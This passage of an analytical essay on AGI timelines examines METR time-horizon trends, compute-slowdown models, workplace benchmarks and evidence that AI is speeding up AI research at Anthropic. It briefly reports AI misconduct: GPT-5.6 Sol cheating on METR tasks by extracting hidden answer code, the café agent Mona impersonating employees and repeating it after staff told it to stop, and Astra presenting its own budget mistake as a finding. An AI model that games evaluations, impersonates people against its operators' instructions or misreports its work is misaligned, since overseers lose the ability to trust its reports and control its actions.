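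Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well. The straight lines and the accelerating curves give similar forecasts for 2027 but very different ones for 2032, and there isn't enough data to choose between them.

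A fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. The test has only about a year of results for older models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that accelerated all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

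If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year from its trend value of 170 at the end of 2026, it will reach 198 by the end of 2028 and 254 by the end of 2032. At the older rate of 6 points a year, it would reach 182 and 206 on those dates. The 28-point rise to 198 is slightly larger than the rise from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, which took less than two years. The rise to 254 has no familiar comparison, and current benchmarks will probably reach their ceilings long before then, so the score will depend on tests that nobody has written yet.

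No ECI score corresponds to AGI, and a single number hides uneven progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models with the highest ECI scores on Epoch AI's own work, and even they fell short of the institute's standard for its employees.

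### How much do the measurement problems matter?

METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. In version 1.1, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the completion times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the set. The November update extends the range of task lengths, but METR still relies on estimates of how long people would need.

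The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If a test set happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate barely changes. An error in the growth rate would affect the forecast far more. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, halving a model's horizon delayed the predicted date for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

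The slope has its own weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose at all for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness probably exaggerated progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes. It doesn't explain the later speed, because the horizon still doubled about every four months between o3 (2 hours, April 2025) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026), a range where Fithian found that difficulty rose nearly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

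Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

People who know the code work much faster than METR's testers, who were new to it. On a few real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times, so a 310-hour horizon might correspond to only 17 to 62 hours of an experienced employee's work. The gap may be smaller for month-long tasks, because newcomers have time to learn the code.

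A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks, but the result on a given task is more predictable than a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a user could learn which jobs to give it. METR's human testers also failed often. Their time horizon, measured the same way, was about 1.5 hours, partly because the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early.

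For very high reliability, METR has no direct measurement, because it would need many more short tasks and almost no errors in scoring them. The fitted curve gives a rough idea. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is

1 ÷ 5^(log 99 ÷ log 4) ≈ 1/200

of it. A model with a 310-hour horizon at 50% would then manage about an hour and a half at 99%. The ends of a fitted curve are its least trustworthy part, so this is only an order of magnitude.

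The tasks are also nearly all self-contained software work with automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Within the original set, models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on less messy ones.

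If growth rates really are similar everywhere, each of these corrections becomes a delay:

| Correction | Horizon shorter by | Delay, 7-month doubling | Delay, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% reliability | 5x | 16 months | 9 months |
| Comparison with someone who knows the code | 5–18x | 16–29 months | 9–17 months |
| Work at which AI is much weaker | 100x (illustrative) | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
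| 99% reliability | 200x | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |

The corrections can also combine. If an employer wants an AI to do a month of an experienced programmer's work with 80% reliability, the first two both apply, for a combined factor of 25 to 90. That moves the date on the seven-month trend from June 2028 to between early 2031 and spring 2032, and the date on the four-month trend from August 2027 to 2029. Both trends therefore meet this stricter standard by 2032 but not by 2028, if they last that long.

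### What if compute grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what would happen to time horizons if companies could no longer expand their computing power as quickly. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. F is whatever relationship connects effective compute to the horizon. In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

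If E keeps growing at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Both sources of progress then depend on compute. Since horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown exponentially, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that

growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

where growth is logarithmic and c is a constant. If compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, its logarithm halves, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

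To check the relationship, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the developers had used nearly the same methods for every size. Models trained with ten times as much compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to a straight line over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

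The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays grow further, and even week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

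The model assumes that experimental compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes the important possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Including human researchers' contribution changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The dates already look too late. If horizons double every seven months and reach month-long tasks in 2029, they would reach week-long tasks about 14 months earlier, in roughly 2028. In METR's latest results, GPT-6 Astra reached week-long tasks in 2026. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth, so c has not stayed constant. Reasoning training seems to have raised it, and another change in method could raise or lower it.

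The proportional rule can still show how a slowdown would affect the newer trends. Suppose that horizons grow from 16 hours in mid-2026 as before, and that compute growth halves at the start of 2028:

| Doubling time before 2028 | Doubling time from 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 170 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1,000 hours | 66,000 hours |

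With the slowdown, the seven-month trend would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability at the very end of 2028, about six months later than without it. The four-month trend would reach them in August 2027, before the slowdown began. The slowdown would have a much larger effect on 2032. The seven-month trend would by then reach tasks of just under one working year instead of 18 working years, so AI would miss the stricter standard of a month of an experienced programmer's work at 80% reliability, which requires a horizon of at least 4,200 hours.

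## Does skill at well-defined tasks carry over to whole jobs?

Besides writing code, programmers have to find out what customers want and persuade other teams to change their plans. METR's trend comes almost entirely from tasks that are already specified and can be graded automatically, so it may be weak evidence of how well AI can do the rest of the job.

Todd sets out this objection himself and considers it the best case against his view. According to the objection, AI will become superhuman wherever a computer can check the answer, but will have difficulty with messy tasks, which have unclear goals, much context and slow or doubtful feedback. A chief executive, for example, has to decide what deserves attention, may wait years for the results of a decision, and may never find out whether it was right. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can't teach this work directly, because no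 program can score an attempt. Pretraining doesn't make up for this, because people seldom write down how they do the work. If most jobs consist largely of messy tasks, AI could keep breaking benchmark records and still replace few people.

Todd's example is a software engineer for whom coding is half the job. If AI makes a fraction p of a job s times faster and leaves the rest alone, output is multiplied by

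1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If coding is half of a job and AI makes it ten times faster, output rises to 1.8 times its original level. Even instant coding would only double output. If AI sped up 90% of the job tenfold, output would rise to 5.3 times its original level, and the remaining tenth would limit it to 10 times however fast the AI became.

In this scenario AI remains an excellent tool, but people still limit how much work gets done. Todd adds that such tools might not earn enough to justify training runs costing more than $10 billion, in which case progress would slow sharply after about 2028. That part of the objection now looks weak, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is already running at about $100 billion a year, from products that still need human supervision.

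### From single tasks to a working café

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers. Professionals with at least 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and graders compare an AI's answer with a human expert's. At release, the best models won about 40% of the time. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin puts the chance that a grader prefers the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's at under 5%.

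People graded the first round and AI systems graded the later ones, perhaps more generously. The improvement still looks real, because AI graders had preferred the human answers less than a year earlier. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* traces most of the early losses to poor formatting and failure to follow instructions exactly, which developers can train away. But every task in GDPval is already defined. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes OpenAI's own caution that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks".

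Vending-Bench 2 simulates a small business. The model gets $500 and a vending machine, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and tries to make as much money as possible. In mid-2025, models finished with about $1,000. A year later they finished with about $10,000, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Models rarely work out how to win before they act, which a sensible person would do. But some of the shortfall arises because developers have trained certain recent models to avoid the cutthroat tactics that make the most money, and because the winning strategy is an odd one, which is to persuade suppliers to sell stock for almost nothing and then sell only high-margin goods.

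Two newer tests simulate office work. AA-Briefcase, released in mid-2026, contains projects that would take a person about a month, in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The model has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance people's conflicting demands. Fable 5 did many parts well but fully completed a project only about 3% of the time. ORGWorld simulates a nine-hour workday in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

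Paid freelance work gives a less artificial comparison. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index launched, in October 2025 according to Import AI (2026), the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, all published by July 2026. The newer models also had better scaffolding, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional's work on about five projects in six, though it beat experts on nearly all of GDPval's tasks.

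Some researchers have given agents real responsibilities. In a project called AI Village, teams of models have raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of their tasks and needed human help, while recent ones stay on task but spend too long planning.

Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of two real businesses. Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas and manages them over a messaging app. It also arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it made up. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon employee to get an alcohol licence, and when staff told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

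In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, so it must have spent about $26,000. Sales covered 40% of that. A shop in San Francisco, which an agent called Luna runs on a Claude model, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning. The losses are weaker evidence than the behaviour staff observed, because neither business was compared with one run by a person with the same budget and premises, and most new cafés fail within a few years anyway.

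### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people had done as part of their work there and found that AI failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job*). He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

By October, Epoch had tried six models on a larger set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which Mantell and Stewart describe in its newsletter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

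Every piece of work at that level would have gone back to an employee for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced one too crowded to read. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

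In November, Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard. But scores on this test will tend to understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Is the gap closing?

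Performance on messy work is clearly improving. Whether it is catching up with performance on well-defined work depends on how one measures the difference. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both have results from autumn 2025 and mid-2026, so a comparison between them shows the problem:

| Way of measuring progress | GDPval, 40% to about 95% | Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 15.8% | Faster progress on |
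|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 55 | 13 | GDPval |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.4 | 6.3 | Remote Labor Index |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 28 | 7 | GDPval |
| Failure rate divided by | 12 | 1.2 | GDPval |

None of these is the correct measure. A score near a test's maximum has little room to rise, and a score near zero can multiply with a few extra successes. Wiblin doubts that "20% better at clean tasks, but only 10% better at messy tasks" has a clear meaning. He considers the relative speed of progress on clean and messy tasks one of the most important open questions in forecasting AGI, and knows of no evaluation that could answer it.

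METR's time horizon avoids some of this by measuring every task in human working time, but that requires tasks with a known length and an agreed definition of success, and running a café has neither. Long projects are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think ordinary benchmarks can't measure them. They favour "open-world evaluations", which study a single long attempt at a real task in detail.

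Such studies are easy to misread. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not report how many tries it took to write. Whoever wrote it had presumably already done much of the messy work.

All-or-nothing scoring adds another distortion. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in 0.7^10, or about 3%, of projects, which is also Fable 5's result on AA-Briefcase. At 93% per requirement, it would complete about half of them. Real requirements aren't independent, but this calculation shows how a model could improve steadily at messy work for years while finishing few additional projects, and then take over much of that work quite quickly.

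The best evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published data on how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the same models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

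A constant gap of 33 to 41 times would only delay the projected dates. It equals a little over five doublings, which would take about 20 months if horizons double every four months and about three years if they double every seven. The earlier projections for month-long tasks at 80% reliability would move to early 2030 on the fast trend and late 2032 on the slow one. If the gap keeps growing, both dates are too early. Four months of data from one company are too few to show that it will, and Naam's METR figures are estimates rather than measurements. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to read METR's trend as a forecast for jobs.

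Todd's main reply to the objection is METR's trend itself, because longer tasks require a model to handle more context and more abstract work. Naam's comparison weakens that reply. Todd adds that long tasks probably break down into shorter ones, such as making a plan and carrying out its first step, so skill at short tasks might eventually produce skill at long ones. This works only if the model can also choose the right pieces, which is what the agents in Vending-Bench and the San Francisco shop did worst. Todd's case gets more support from spillover, meaning improvement at messy work from training on checkable work. Models improved enormously on GDPval, even though most of its answers can't be checked automatically. But developers may also have trained models on similar documents with AI graders, and they have not published experiments that would separate the effect of that training from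 spillover. More reinforcement learning might be enough to reach human level at messy work if spillover is strong, but if it is weak, the same spending would produce superhuman programmers that still can't run a small business.

### Are some abilities missing altogether?

A more radical version of the objection holds that current models lack something essential, which more training of the same kind won't supply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the missing ability is learning on the job, known as continual learning. A new employee is often of little use for weeks and becomes valuable by absorbing corrections and local knowledge. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it begins each job with the same skills, plus any notes its software has kept. Wiblin recalls a common theme in the interviews Patel published in 2025, that AI would not do significant jobs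 until developers solved continual learning or found some other major improvement.

Events soon tested a strong form of that claim. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, he said the new agents were transforming his profession. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning in those two months. The most likely explanation is that more compute and reinforcement learning had reduced the error rate at each step until delegating a long task became quicker than doing it.

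So useful agents did not need continual learning. Jobs may still require it, since the agents of late 2025 mastered only well-specified projects lasting hours. The lead that METR's maintainers had over newcomers to their code gives a rough idea of how much experience helps. A single reprimand would keep most employees from attempting impersonation a second time, as Mona did.

Another candidate is the ability to learn from few examples. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, has long argued that intelligence means acquiring new skills efficiently rather than having many of them. Yarrow Bouchard, one of the firmest sceptics about AGI by 2032, also stresses that models need far more examples than people do. The latest ARC environments test this ability fairly directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a tester who says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline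 on 96% of levels.

That seriously weakens the claim that models cannot learn anything unfamiliar quickly. It does less to answer Bouchard's point about the training beforehand, which still takes vastly more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The puzzles are also small environments that respond immediately to every action. Fable 5.1 drew a crowded chart even after seeing many good ones, which suggests that models are much worse at learning from examples when the lesson is a matter of taste.

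Sceptics have also doubted that models can have original insights. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. It listed possible lines of attack and worked through them until one succeeded. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so they had not tried hard to refute it. The proof was laborious and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have encountered. In July, Wiblin thought the model's approach was too methodical to change his forecast. He was waiting for AI to suddenly reconceive a problem, and was a little surprised that it had not achieved more in mathematics.

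The results of the following autumn remove much of that doubt. Dana Moshkovitz described the Unique Games proof as a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine what they have read. Models no longer seem to lack original insight, at least in mathematics.

Mathematicians can check a proof, however, while most research has no such test. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Together with Epoch's findings, this suggests that models can produce new ideas but are poor at recognising the good ones without an external check. If so, their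 weakness in original research is another case of the messy-task problem and will shrink or persist with that problem.

### What happens to the rest of the job?

Some critics of short forecasts now accept most of the evidence for rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and argue that most evaluations of how well AI can do AI research measure the verifiable kind. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that agents had written from start to finish. They plan to repeat these tests regularly as models improve, which would produce some of the trend data that forecasters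 lack.

They also expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later note, Narayanan explains why even automating every task might not do so. People can hand an AI anything they understand well enough to specify, but the work between tasks remains, and it is both hard to define and essential. Narayanan cites software as a precedent, because many companies where AI now writes nearly all the code have increased their output moderately and still need engineers.

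The precedent is persuasive about employment over the next few years. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because deciding what to do next is itself a cognitive task, and the range of tasks people can specify has grown every year. Slow adoption also doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, since an AI could meet a definition of AGI years before most employers reorganised their work around it.

How much the objection counts against AGI by 2028 depends on how AGI is defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out dealing with other people and most jobs. Under a definition like his, AI could count as AGI by 2028 despite a few weaknesses at messy tasks. If AGI must do almost all remote work, or beat top experts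 at virtually everything, developers would first have to remove nearly all of those weaknesses.

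## Could AI systems speed up AI research before growth slows?

Automating AI research would affect the dates more than automating any other job. Companies cannot keep expanding their research staff at recent rates far into the 2030s, and computing power will probably grow more slowly sometime after 2028. AI systems that do a growing share of the research could still keep algorithms improving, or make them improve faster. If overall progress sped up, extending past trends would put every milestone too late. At twice the trend rate from the start of 2027, developers would reach the level the trend predicts for the end of 2030 by the end of 2028, and the level it predicts for the end of 2038 by the end of 2032.

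Doubling the rate of progress to account for AI's help only makes sense for trends from before AI helped much with research. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever AI has contributed, so doubling that rate of progress would count AI's help twice.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most evidence came from AI companies' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on what METR called unprecedented access to a company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased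 models.

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Range across alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9x |
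| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and the team was not unanimous.

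The 1.4x figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline claim. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.9x, Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about 23 months at its old pace, compared with about 17 months at 1.4x.

Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off improvement and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but a jump combined with a faster pace could still fit the data. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. For a forecast,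 only the slope matters much, because a jump from one unusually good model may not happen again.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but received free use of the models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

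The assessment also shows that the public learns about such changes late. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than 2x. The confidential version acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

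All these estimates cover well-specified tasks. The index could rise twice as fast while progress on messy work speeds up much less, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. That leaves AI assistance and ordinary causes such as hiring, which an Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest factor. METR thinks non-AI causes played a large part in late 2025 but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

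It is easier to describe how AI helps researchers than to measure how much it helps. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more. People still direct this work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

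Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project convert METR's two estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Applying the same share to the lower estimate of 1.4x gives only 1.3x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The lower estimate is therefore close to what he expected, while the higher one implies that a well-informed forecaster was far too cautious.

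Other evidence on AI's contribution is weaker, and most of it gives much higher figures. The Decoder reports that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produces about eight times as much code as before, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code they would not have thought worth an afternoon's work. A reader of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa on the eightfold figure made a similar point about product ideas, arguing that a team can test more of them but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa himself was estimating how much faster the researchers had become, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with the result.

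Employees' own estimates have risen from about 2x to 4x, and then to about 12x with the most capable internal model in informal Slack polls in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the 4x figure and cited Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x. People find it hard to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and they may count tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed interviewing employees who had thought carefully about such distortions instead of averaging everyone's first guess.

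A controlled trial should avoid these problems, but trials have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. A year later, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI than in the first study, but could not say by how much. Lower pay had changed which developers took part, and those running several agents at once could not reliably record how long each task took.

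### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

A 2x speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR employee who took no part in the assessment, works backwards from METR's result in three steps.

First, growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole change in effective compute. With the rates in Todd's sum:

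- normal pace: 4 × 3 = 12x a year
- twice the pace: 12² = 144x a year
- share left for algorithms: 144 ÷ 4 = 36x a year, instead of 3x

36x is about 3.3 times as much progress as 3x when measured in powers of ten. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's numbers.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour (L) and experiment compute (K) matter equally, a simple model is

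speed of algorithmic progress = √(L × K)

With K unchanged, algorithms improve two to three times as fast only if labour rises four to nine times.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, this would require about a 10x increase in labour. She compares this with every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

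Her estimate is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the match only weakly supports it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, which critics of fast forecasts dispute.

### Would a shortage of compute cap the gain?

Suppose a company's experiments each take a week to prepare and a week to run on a cluster. AI that prepares experiments ten times faster cuts the total from 14 days to 7.7, and instant preparation cuts it to 7. Adding more AI researchers can at most double the company's pace, because each experiment still needs a week on the cluster.

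Cotra's square-root formula has no such cap. Economists use a more general formula that includes both cases:

speed = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Cotra's, and at −1 it gives the two-week example. With experiment compute held at 1, the results are:

| Research labour | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
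|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 10x | 6x | 2x |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32x | 2x |

The first two columns give nearly the same results at 10x labour, so we cannot use the present speed-up to distinguish between them. They give completely different results for a vast automated workforce.

One reply to the objection is that good researchers need fewer experiments. They notice a bug before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or choose a small test that is as informative as a large one. AI could do this work on a scale that no company could match by hiring people. The reply is weaker for ideas that can only be tested at full size, because careful thought can't replace those runs.

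METR's figures provide a rough check on the 2x cap in the two-week example. If AI has sped up overall progress 1.7x, algorithms must be improving 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast as before, depending on whether their normal rate is 10x or 3x a year. That speed-up already exceeds the cap. If AI has sped up overall progress only 1.3x, algorithms are improving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and a 2x cap remains possible. What happens next therefore depends heavily on whether METR's 1.9x or its 1.4x is nearer the truth, assuming that AECI scores still follow effective compute as steadily as they used to.

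Published work has not settled this question. In their 2025 model, which delayed month-long tasks by four years, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that experiment compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill has since co-written *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with eight other economists. In a METR note on that paper (2026), he and a co-author list several things that might cut an acceleration short: too little data, too little compute for training, for experiments or for running the AI researchers, or skills that turn out to be useful only in AI research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They call their numerical estimates very loose.

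*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Could the speed-up feed on itself?

Unlike human labour, AI labour becomes more plentiful as algorithms improve. With a more efficient model, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. Forethought argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. In its economic model, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against this feedback.

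Tadepalli estimates r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the automated workforce grows in step with efficiency and nothing else limits research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last when r is above 1, and later when r is below 1. Tadepalli's interval for r, 0.45 to 2.52, includes both outcomes.

The need for compute to run experiments makes runaway growth harder. If compute matters as much as labour and stays fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies research input by only √2, an increase of about 41%, and runaway growth requires r to exceed 2. A value of 2 is inside the interval but near the top. However, each generation of AI researchers is more skilled as well as more numerous, which lowers the threshold.

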